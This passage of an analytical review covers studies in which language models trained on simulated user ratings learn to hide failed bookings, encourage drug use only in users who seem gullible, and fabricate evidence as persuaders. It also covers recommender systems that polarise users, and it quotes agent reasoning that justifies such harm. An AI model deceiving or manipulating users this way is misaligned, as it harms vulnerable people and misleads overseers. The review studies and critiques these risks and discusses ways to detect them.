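| Risky advice | 5.66 | 7.68 | 9.50 | 6.36 |
| Political questions | 4.54 | 2.46 | 8.41 | 9.62 |

The agent trained on risky advice had no training on failed bookings, yet it achieved almost 90% of the improvement that came from training on bookings directly. Williams and colleagues read its replies and found that it consistently lied about the booking. The therapy agent pleased political users almost as much as the agent trained on political questions did.

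The spread went in only some directions. Training on bookings barely changed the ratings elsewhere, and political training didn't change the ratings for bookings and barely changed those for therapy. One possible reason is that the untrained model already tended to agree about politics, so political training had less caution to remove. Encouraging a drug addict or a transplant patient conflicts much more with safety training, and an agent that learns to do this may become less careful in general. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation. The margins of error cover only the variation between conversations, so they don't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

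GPT-4o-mini rated the advice agent during training, but Llama rated its bookings. The agent's habit of hiding bad news earned high ratings from Llama too, so it is unlikely that the agent had merely found wording that happens to please GPT-4o-mini. A proper test of this would keep the task the same and change only the simulated user.

### How the trained agent justified itself

Williams and colleagues also had a trained agent write out its reasoning before each reply in a "scratchpad" hidden from the user. They used an agent from a therapy run in which 10% of the users were gameable. The researchers note that the agent had never used a scratchpad during training, so training had put no direct pressure on what it wrote there.

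The agent's reasoning still changed. Pedro, a restaurant owner trying to give up methamphetamine, wrote that he was exhausted and afraid of losing his job. In the scratchpad, the agent wrote that a therapist had a duty to make him feel worthy and hopeful, and it treated the drug as the way to do that. It planned to present the drug as a necessary evil and leave out the negative consequences, and then it recommended a small dose.

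Nearly all the harmful replies came with a justification of this kind, which appealed to the user's good. To test how far this went, Williams and colleagues invented a user who had never taken methamphetamine, and wrote in his profile that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him painfully. In most of the 20 responses they sampled, the agent declared the doctors wrong. In some, it reversed the facts and reasoned that he would die if he didn't take the drug. One response advised him against taking it, which was the only time in the analysis that writing out its reasoning led the agent to give up a harmful recommendation.

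Williams and colleagues call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), after the human habit of building a case for what one already wants to do. When the researchers asked the agent whether recommending substance use is ever excusable, it still answered that it never is, but it did not apply this rule to users whose profiles resembled those that had rewarded approval. In one test, the researchers posed as an outside observer and pointed out that the agent had given other people the opposite advice. The agent admitted that it had tailored its answer and defended this as meeting the user's needs.

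The researchers tentatively suggest that the agent learned in training to give users reasons why a bad idea was a good one, and may then have used the same reasons in its private notes.

In rare cases the agent wrote openly sinister motives in its scratchpad, such as wanting to keep a sense of power over the user's life. These statements are not reliable evidence of its real motives. The agent had been instructed to state its goal, ask why it had that goal, and keep asking until it reached the "root" of its motivation. A model pressed this hard may invent a motive, and without such extreme instructions the agent's reasoning was shallow and vague. Other research has found that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

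The plans in the scratchpad are better evidence than the motives, because anyone can compare them with the reply that follows. Pedro's agent planned to omit the dangers and did so. A monitor reading the scratchpad would have found a clear warning, though it would have had to disregard much talk about the user's welfare.

The scratchpad also changed the agent's behaviour in the booking setting where, without it, the trained agent typically pretended that the tool had worked and made up details. With the scratchpad, the agent stopped inventing information but still did not mention the error. When a customer wanted to fly to Bali, the agent planned in its scratchpad to praise the beaches and offer general help, reasoning that mentioning the error was "not helpful".

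### The objection that the ratings invited it

An obvious objection is that the researchers built the flaws in by writing rating prompts under which harmful replies would score well. Harmful replies then appeared. Carroll acknowledged this when an audience member asked how to determine whether a user is gameable, answering that the team had set up the simulated users themselves.

Williams and colleagues reply that the outcome was still not guaranteed, because safety training had often made the highest-scoring replies rare, and the method could find them only by random sampling. They suggest that training built on small differences between harmless replies. A slightly more indulgent answer would score slightly better, and updating the model on it would make a bolder one likely enough to appear in the next round. If so, a safe starting model offers less protection than its first answers suggest.

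Their other reply is that the experiments were meant to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings. They accept that only experiments in real use could show how often it does. A small minority of gameable users may be enough for it to emerge, because in a further therapy run the agent learned to target such users when they made up only 2% of the total. Some real users might even reward harmful replies on purpose, to steer the chatbot towards giving them.

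The objection is strongest for therapy talk and political questions, where the simulated user's prompt spells out the preference that the agent learned to satisfy. Those results are good evidence that ratings can override safety training in a small model, but they give little reason to think that a simulated user written in good faith would rate the agent that way.

The booking result is more convincing because real customers dislike errors too, although the prompt may have exaggerated the dislike. Replies from the untrained model, which were mostly honest, averaged only 2.9 out of 10, and many real customers would give a higher rating to an agent that told them the system was down. Under the formula in the previous section with β = 1, a gap of 5.4 points between a lie and an honest reply multiplies the odds of the lie by more than 200. If customers gave honest replies a 6, the gap would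 shrink to 2.3 points and the factor to about 10, so the incentive to lie would be much weaker but would remain. These figures are rough because KTO does not follow that formula exactly.

The constant failures are also artificial, since a working service might see one failure in hundreds of bookings. An agent trained with so few failures would have far fewer chances to learn the lie and fewer occasions to tell it.

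The team ran no tests with real users. They would have had to release each new version of the agent, collect ratings and train again, which is expensive. Doing so would also have exposed people to a chatbot that was learning to encourage addiction. Instead, they cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human judges when less was at stake.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback or engagement. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot from the company Chai. The researchers think the published screenshots look consistent with what their own agents learned. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a handful of cases is too few to separate the effect of training from other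 differences between the platforms and their users.

### Longer conversations

The theory of changing preferences predicts that an agent has more to gain from influencing a user when it has more time to benefit from the change. But Williams and colleagues studied conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with conversations of one or two turns.

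They attribute this to their training method, which became unstable over longer conversations. The method treats every reply in a highly rated conversation as a good reply, which is a tolerable approximation when there are only two. In a conversation with ten replies, flattery in the third turn may be what produces the high rating, but the update reinforces the other nine replies just as strongly. The agent therefore gets only a faint signal about which replies led to the rating.

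The result therefore provides little evidence about methods that can assign credit to individual turns. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. This is reasonable, but their experiments do not support it, because the agent learned everything they demonstrated from conversations in which it spoke once or twice.

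## Harm aimed only at susceptible users

In the therapy runs described so far, every simulated user wanted approval for a harmful habit. This is unrealistic, because many people who ask for help with gambling would rate a hard truth higher than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the training with mixed populations, in which as few as 2% of users were gameable, meaning that they wanted such approval. The agent learned to encourage harmful habits in that minority and still gave sound advice to nearly everyone else.

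### What distinguished the two groups

The two groups differed in the character traits in the agent's notes. The model that wrote the profiles was told to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions. The opening messages differed too. A gameable IT manager with high blood pressure asked whether it was too late for him to quit smoking. A nurse from the other group, who had spent her course savings on lottery tickets, wrote that she needed help to break free.

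The remaining difference was in the rating prompt, where the agent could not see it. The users who were not gameable wanted the chatbot to advise against the habit rather than approve of it.

The agent treated gameable users about equally badly whatever their share of the population, even at 2%. To isolate the cause, the researchers replaced the two gullible traits of Pedro, the restaurant owner with a methamphetamine addiction, and kept the rest of his profile and his message the same. The new Pedro was willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family and open to other ways of managing stress. The agent had recommended a small dose to the original Pedro, but it told the new one that he didn't need the drug for his job and suggested exercise or meditation.

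An even shorter profile was enough to elicit harmful advice. When a user asked whether to try methamphetamine for the first time, the agent advised strongly against it if the user had no profile, but recommended it if the profile contained only two gullible traits.

### When targeting pays

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why training favours this split. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, harmful validation raises the rating by 0.2 with a gameable user and lowers it by 0.6 with anyone else. Let g be the gameable share of the population. An agent that validates everyone changes its average rating by

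0.2g − 0.6(1 − g)

which is positive only if g is above 75%.

The agent can instead validate only those users who show some cue. Let h be the hit rate, which is the share of gameable users who show the cue, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other users who show it. The change in the average rating is then

0.2gh − 0.6(1 − g)f

This is positive for any g above zero if there are no false alarms, and otherwise as long as f/h is below g / (3(1 − g)).

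| Gameable share | Change if the agent validates everyone | Change with a perfect cue | Highest false-alarm rate, as a share of the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.58 | +0.004 | 0.7% |
| 10% | −0.52 | +0.02 | 3.7% |
| 50% | −0.20 | +0.10 | 33% |
| 80% | +0.04 | +0.16 | no limit |

More than three-quarters of the users whom the agent validates must be gameable, however rare such users are overall. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue that identifies 90% of them can misfire on at most about 0.6% of the others.

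The ratings in the therapy experiment favoured the harmful strategy somewhat more than these invented numbers do. When all users in training were gameable, training raised their ratings by 4.3 points and lowered those of users who wanted to stop by 5.4. With those figures, validating everyone raises the average rating if more than about 56% of users are gameable. If only 2% are, validating just the users who seem gameable raises it as long as the false-alarm rate is below about 1.6% of the hit rate. The simulated cue was easily accurate enough, because a gullible profile always came with a rater who rewarded approval.

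Training can pick up an average gain as small as 0.004 because it reinforces a reply in the context where it earned its rating, so the agent mainly needs enough gameable users to learn from. Williams and colleagues argue in their summary of the work that the absolute number of such users matters more than their share, much as a language model can learn about Paris without Paris filling 5% of its training text. A service with a million rated conversations would have 1,000 from a group that makes up only 0.1% of its users.

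Paid raters who judge other people's conversations are harder to target than users who rate their own. The agent usually knows nothing about the paid raters, so it can only learn tricks that work on them on average. When users rate their own conversations, the agent can learn to use a trick only on those whose messages suggest they will rate it highly.

### Cues that do not mention gullibility

Williams and colleagues worried that describing users as gullible in their profiles made the gameable ones too easy to identify. They tried four other ways of distinguishing gameable users from the rest, each time with half the users gameable.

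In two of these runs, the agent had no notes and had to judge from the user's messages whether the user was susceptible. When the messages made this fairly clear, the agent learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes. When it was hard to tell, the agent struggled in conversations with one reply but not in those with two.

In another run, gameable users and other users sent identical opening messages, so the agent could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. The false-alarm rate was 27% of the hit rate, within the 33% limit in the table. If both rates and the illustrative ratings stayed the same, harmful behavior would lower the agent's average rating when fewer than about 44% of users were gameable. But Williams and colleagues expect both rates to depend on the mix of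 users.

The last run included the notes again, but the groups differed only in their favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, which their profiles showed through details such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The agent learned to harm the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful, so it tries fewer harmful replies.

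These runs show that an agent can discover a cue on its own, even an arbitrary one, but not that a vague cue would be enough at 2%, where the agent has much less room for error.

### Earlier simulations of recommender systems

Researchers studying recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos in a person's feed, had already seen programs learn to identify a simulated user's type and exploit it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns a reward when the user clicks.

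Each simulated user has a hidden probability of clicking on each source. A strongly left-wing user starts at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect loosely on studies of social media. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each choice will bring.

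With left-wing and right-wing users, the trained recommender first tried different sources to infer their political leaning. It then showed them mostly articles from the other side, although they rarely clicked on these. For the second half of the session, it showed them articles from their own side, which they were now more likely to click. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, because no article it could show would polarise that user. It followed the same three phases with simulated users it had not been trained on.

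A crude recommender whose strategy was not aimed at polarising users earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the result shows that a recommender can find such an effect but does not measure how strong the effect is in real people.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied users whose tastes drift towards what they expect to see. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably and are easier to please. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards those tastes and scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that planned only one step ahead. But when judged by the users' original tastes, it scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the one-step recommender.

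The researchers then changed the reward so that recommendations also had to suit the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score based on their original tastes rose to 6.21.

In one test, they fitted a model of the user to past recommendations and clicks, trained a recommender on that model, and then tried it on the original simulated users. The recommender manipulated those users too, scoring 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 when judged by their original tastes. A learned simulator can therefore be accurate enough for a recommender to learn manipulation that works on the population being imitated, although here that population was itself a set of equations.

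### A backdoor that nobody planted

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Usually an attacker plants it, for instance by adding examples to the training data. Williams and colleagues point out that their targeted agents behave the same way, with the user's profile as the trigger, though nobody intended it. The agent trained on favourite colours comes closest to a classic backdoor because its trigger is unrelated to the harm.

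The same process can look like successful personalisation, since the agent is adapting to what each user rewards. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could even deliberately or accidentally create a backdoor through their feedback, one that only a profile like theirs would trigger.

General safety tests seldom include the trigger. Williams and colleagues ran their trained agents on three public benchmarks. The first uses 1,070 quiz questions to measure whether the model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. In the second, the model gives feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, and the benchmark measures whether the feedback is more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the third, the model completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

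Benchmark scores barely changed. Agents trained on therapy or political questions with only gameable users became slightly more sycophantic and toxic, while the agent trained on risky advice became less sycophantic. The therapy agent trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the untrained model. Adding standard safety examples to the therapy training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement.

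The missing trigger only partly explains the benchmarks' failure, because they also missed most of the change in agents that had learned to encourage everyone. Their quiz questions and poems are a poor test of whether a chatbot will encourage someone to gamble.

### How developers could detect it

Testing the agent on the kind of conversations it trained on is more promising, because those conversations contain whatever trigger it learned. Outsiders usually can't do this, since they don't have the training conversations. In the therapy setting, a judge model could detect most of the harmful replies.

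An average over a random sample can still mislead. If 2% of users are gameable, 100 random conversations have about a 13% chance of including none of them. In a larger sample, testers can easily dismiss a harm rate of around 2% as judge error. They therefore need to read the flagged replies and compare results between types of user.

Paired conversations that differ only in persona, like the two versions of Pedro, provide a more direct test. If the agent keeps recommending exercise to one persona and methamphetamine to the other over repeated samples, the persona is the cause. Choosing which trait to vary is difficult. Pairs that differed in age or education would not have exposed the agent trained on favourite colours, so it makes sense to vary traits that appear in the training profiles.

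In an online discussion of the work, a member of Williams's team guessed that adding the gullible traits to the benchmark prompts would produce much more sycophantic and toxic answers, though the team had not yet tried it. They also thought it would be practical for developers to run regular tests with each user's stored memory in place, but that these tests would probably catch only some of the harm.

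Some recent safety tests leave out the user's persona. *WildSEEK* (2026) checks whether answers are safe for children, elderly people and people with mental illness, but the model learns about the user only from clues in the question. This is a reasonable test of default behaviour, though it would not reveal harm that depends on a stored profile.

### Different treatment by released models

Released models treat users differently in paired tests, though these tests don't establish whether training on feedback is the cause. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models the same multiple-choice questions with different short biographies of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English.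 Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the user was described as both, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that raters with less expertise reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested 14 models, since superseded, on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person when it shouldn't. Models were tested with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement for every model, by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The study shows that models adjust how often they agree based on the person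 described, an ability that targeting requires, but it did not single out vulnerable people.

A model may also guess that a user wants validation but not provide it. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model trained towards antisocial behaviour assumed more often than other models that users were seeking validation, yet it was no more sycophantic. Training on user ratings could make such a model more sycophantic, because it rewards the model for acting on these guesses.

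### How clear real users' cues are

Real users don't come with a profile stating that they believe whatever the chatbot tells them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they describe, and the therapy profiles seem to be an example. The simulated patients were also easy to identify from what they said. In longer conversations, their prompt stated what they wanted and instructed them to press for decisive answers and seek validation.

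A commercial assistant, however, may remember months of conversation. Williams and colleagues used the notes partly as a stand-in for what an agent could learn about someone from that much conversation.

Human ratings contain at least one cue that could help an agent identify susceptible users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons between replies and found that raters preferred validating replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The overall preference was modest. In the collection where it was strongest, raters preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%. This suggests a much weaker link between cue and rating than in the simulation, where the link was perfect.

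Thumbs-up ratings from real users also suggest that some users reward unhealthy conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Claude that could undermine a user's grasp of reality, values or control over their own actions received positive ratings more often than usual. Positive ratings were much rarer than usual when the user's values or actions appeared to have been distorted already. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and the analysis did not test whether anything about the users predicted their ratings.

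A weak cue would still be enough for milder behaviour. If flattery gains 0.2 with receptive users and loses only 0.05 with the rest, it produces a net gain when more than 20% of the people who receive it are receptive, instead of 75%. Training with real users may therefore be more likely to produce mild flattery of a fairly large group than encouragement of drug use among a few.

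## Training on simulated customers, voters and readers

Many commercial agents have a job other than pleasing the person they are talking to, such as getting an audience to buy a product, vote for a candidate or like a post. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to do this with simulated audiences and measured whether the models became less honest. They report that success with the audience usually came with more deception, invented figures and inflammatory language. (Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.)

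### Twenty film characters as the audience

Each task starts from a real document. In the sales task, the model reads an Amazon description of an electronics product and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the elections task, it turns the biography of a candidate for the US Congress into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it turns a news article into a post meant to get likes. The instructions always tell the model to stay faithful to the source. El and Zou used 1,024 documents per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

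The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model being trained wrote two texts based on each training document, and 20 simulated people each wrote their thoughts and picked one. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short biographies. The published examples of these people are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The simulated people saw the two texts but not the source document, so a simulated customer could not tell whether a watch case was made of silicone.

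One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the thoughts of all 20 characters. These thoughts might show which part of a pitch worked, which a vote does not. Both methods made a single pass through the training data, so they probably put less pressure on the models than the repeated cycles used by Williams and colleagues.

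### How much dishonesty increased

GPT-4o checked the test texts with five yes-or-no questions, whose names are broader than what they measure. "Disinformation" means that the text contains a number or statistic that is not explicitly in the source, so it includes correct figures from the model's general knowledge but not false statements without numbers. "Populism" means that the text uses charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be dishonest. "Harmful encouragement" covers texts that promote dangerous or illegal acts. The misrepresentation question, which draws on US consumer law, is whether the pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct. That question is poorly suited to an advertisement for a product such as a smartwatch.

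| Task and measure | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | Qwen | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| | Llama | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: contests won | Qwen | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| | Llama | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
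| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: contests won | Qwen | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| | Llama | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
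| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: harmful encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

The contests are against the untrained model's text for the same document, and the brackets give relative changes.

The rate rose after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts. Before training, about 17 of 1,024 posts contained a number that was not in the article, and after text feedback about 49 did. Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57, so the two models ended up at similar rates despite starting far apart.

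Most of the other changes are small in absolute terms. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024, and the 14% rise in Llama's to about three. Llama's rise is also doubtful, because GPT-4o checked every pitch for misrepresentation three times and the whole increase comes from one of those runs. In the other two, the untrained and trained Llama both scored 2.54%.

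Chance also affects which texts the models write. If the 1,024 texts are independent draws, the increase in Qwen's social media disinformation after text feedback is about four standard errors, and the increases on the other measures are all less than two. Still, so many small increases would be surprising if training had no effect.

GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators on 16 of 20 texts for harmful encouragement and on 18 of 20 for each of the other measures. Half the texts in each sample were positive, so the comparison can't show how often GPT-4o wrongly flags a text when only one or two in a hundred are positive. Wrongly flagging 1% of accurate pitches would be enough to explain all the misrepresentation it found in the untrained Qwen's pitches.

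El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Success rates rose on average by about as much as before, or more. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, while election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell by 6%. Qwen's social media disinformation again rose after text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%.

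The untrained models had no contact with either audience, so the differences between their rates in the two sets of experiments give a rough idea of the noise. Untrained Llama's rate of social media disinformation was 7.78% in one set and 5.86% in the other. This gap is almost as large as the drop after training, so Llama's apparent improvement may also be due to chance.

### The figures in the abstract

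The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a gain on each task with a harm, but two of the three pairs combine results from different training runs. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% increase with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama's sales rose by 6.3% after rejection fine-tuning, when its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came after Llama was trained with text feedback, which increased sales by 5.9 points.

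The election figures come from two different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's after text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's after rejection fine-tuning, when its vote share rose by only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%, so using Llama's figures throughout makes the rise in disinformation larger and the rise in populism smaller. The social media figures all come from the same model and method, Qwen after text feedback.

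A bigger problem is that the gains and harms are in different units. A "6.3% increase in sales" means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.3% of contests, or 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The harms are relative increases over small starting rates. In percentage points, Qwen's win rate for social media posts was 7.5 points above an even split, and its disinformation rate rose by 3.1 points. The conclusion that modest gains bring "disproportionate" harm depends heavily on this mismatch.

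El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only three versions of a model. The largest relative rise in misrepresentation was in Qwen's sales pitches after rejection fine-tuning, and those pitches won just 50.1% of their contests. This is hard to describe as trading honesty for success, since the model became slightly less honest and gained almost nothing.

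### The test with human buyers

El and Zou then tested whether the sales gain carried over to people. They showed participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by Llama after text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Thirty-eight participants passed the attention checks, 19 for each half of the products. They favoured the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers.

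This is good evidence that the model learned something that appeals to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini, though it is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. The p-value calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, but 19 people judged each pair, and people tend to agree about which of two texts is better. A correlation of 0.2 between choices on the same pair would make the result statistically insignificant.

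El and Zou did not break down the human choices by whether the texts were honest, so the test does not show whether the deceptive texts were the persuasive ones. Rough arithmetic suggests that the deception they measured played a minor part. At the rate in the test set, an average of 1.3 of the 49 trained pitches would contain misrepresentation. Even if those pitches had persuaded every participant who saw them, they would account for about 12 of the 57 choices by which the trained model beat an even split.

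The same limit applies to the simulated audience. If 2.6% of Llama's pitches are misleading and all of them win every vote, they account for at most 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, invented numbers could explain at most 2.4 points of the 7.5-point gain. GPT-4o may have missed other kinds of deception, but most of the gain probably came from something else, such as a livelier style.

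Participants also spent no money and received no product. A real buyer who expects silicone and gets hard plastic can return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise invented facts, so training a model on their feedback might do less harm.

### A judge who believes all the evidence

The link between lying and success is much stronger in a later experiment. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to play the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose records run from 1674 to 1913. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence and makes three arguments. After each one, a simulated judge states the probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for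 correct formatting. Because the list is fixed, an auditing model can check whether the prosecutor has invented evidence.

The prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented. Against a stubborn judge who started at a 10% probability of guilt, the small model Qwen3-4B, as prosecutor, raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps, out of a possible 90. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited a surveillance video from a pub, although the court's records end in 1913.

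A person would probably have questioned the video. The simulated judge was instructed not to, because its prompt states that the prosecutor may withhold evidence but that what it does reveal "is always true". The judge also never saw the evidence list. Wei and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge and as the auditor that counted the fabrications. Given the list, the model could identify invented evidence reasonably well, and human annotators agreed with 95% of its misconduct verdicts in a sample of cases. The judge therefore failed mainly because it lacked the list and had been told to trust the evidence it was shown.

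The prosecutor lied more when trained against a more sceptical judge. After training against a neutral judge who started at 50%, it used false information in 73% of cases, compared with nearly all cases against the stubborn judge. The stubborn judge's prompt required "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence", which many of the real cases presumably lacked. When a sceptical judge can't check the evidence, the easiest way for a prosecutor to meet the higher standard is to invent some.

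Another tactic that became more common during training was telling the judge what to conclude, for example that the evidence now put the probability of guilt above 90%. This may work better on a language model that has to output a number than on a juror. In 8,800 simulated cases, this tactic was among those most closely associated with a high final probability, along with distorting real evidence and inventing new evidence. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, also had a positive association. These correlations don't prove that any given tactic changed the judge's estimate.

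Wei and colleagues also examined whether the prosecutor could tell that its claims were false. They collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, but later models were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications. The models also made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked outside the role. Some of the false claims may therefore have been errors that training rewarded, rather than deliberate deception.

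The prosecutors also made substantially more false claims than the untrained models in tasks outside their training, where they acted as a house seller or a nutritionist. The general trade-off between persuasion and honesty looked similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the stubborn judge. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one model, but the stubborn judge was also told that all evidence is true. None of the listeners were human.

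### Persuaders whose honesty nobody measured

The trial data came from an earlier experiment that rewarded prosecutors in much the same way but did not check their honesty. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini play the court. Some prosecutors trained only against courts told to follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Others trained against a mix of courts, including some that cling to their initial view and some that overreact to evidence.

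Mixed training produced more persuasive prosecutors. In a test against mixed courts, Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of guilt by an average of 0.29 before training, 0.41 after training against Bayesian courts and 0.46 after mixed training. The maximum possible increase was 0.50, because the courts started at 50%. The advantage of mixed training was similar for a Qwen model and small for a Mistral model. Training against varied listeners is also a proposed remedy for simulator exploitation. Here, however, it made the agent better at persuading all kinds of listener, and nobody measured the effect on its honesty.

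Some of the scores are suspiciously high. After training against Bayesian courts, the Mistral prosecutor scored 0.500 with them in the test, which means the court became certain of guilt every time. Real juries at the Old Bailey sometimes acquitted, as one did in 1800 after a neighbour accused George Gowens of snatching a banknote from her hand. Cheng and colleagues describe legitimate improvements in their case studies, such as stressing causal links and anticipating counterarguments. Given what Wei and colleagues found with the same trials, the high scores may also come from invented evidence.

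Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate listener in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. In their simulator, PersuArena, the persuader has to win over someone with a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pressured. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped develop. The listener can accept, accept on one condition, refuse or end the conversation undecided.

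The reward combines this outcome with a judge model's score for strategy and a measure of how the listener's attitude changes. After each turn, the program asks a copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before, and rewards the persuader for any increase in the probability of "yes". Qwen3-4B won full acceptance in 5.0% of 120 test scenarios before this training and 52.5% after it.

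The skill carried over to listeners not used in training. In a subset of 60 scenarios, the persuader won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of cases and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, compared with 52% for Qwen3-14B, the listener used in training. It did better with each of these listeners than any of the untrained models Liu and colleagues compared it with.

PersuArena includes measures for detecting manipulation, but Liu and colleagues report no results from them and no tests with people. The listener is instructed to keep a concern open until the persuader resolves it, for instance with concrete evidence, but cannot verify that evidence. This gives the persuader an opportunity similar to the Old Bailey prosecutor's, but it is unknown whether the persuader learned to take it.

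One result from Liu and colleagues does show a persuader exploiting its listener's self-reports. When they doubled the weight on the attitude questions, acceptance continued to rise in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% in the test scenarios. Asking about the listener's concerns raised the attitude score more than any other conversational move but had no significant effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, did the most for acceptance and the least for the attitude score. Putting too much weight on attitude rewarded the persuader more for making the listener feel understood than for reaching an agreement.

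### Exploiting the audience or learning to persuade

These results could mean that training teaches a model to exploit its particular audience, or that it teaches the model what persuades people. The second explanation fits the sales pitches better, because in the human test people preferred the trained text about as often as GPT-4o-mini did. PersuArena's results with new listeners also support it, but more weakly, since all the listeners are chat models and may share weaknesses that people don't have. Exploitation better explains the prosecutors' inventions, at least the most blatant ones.

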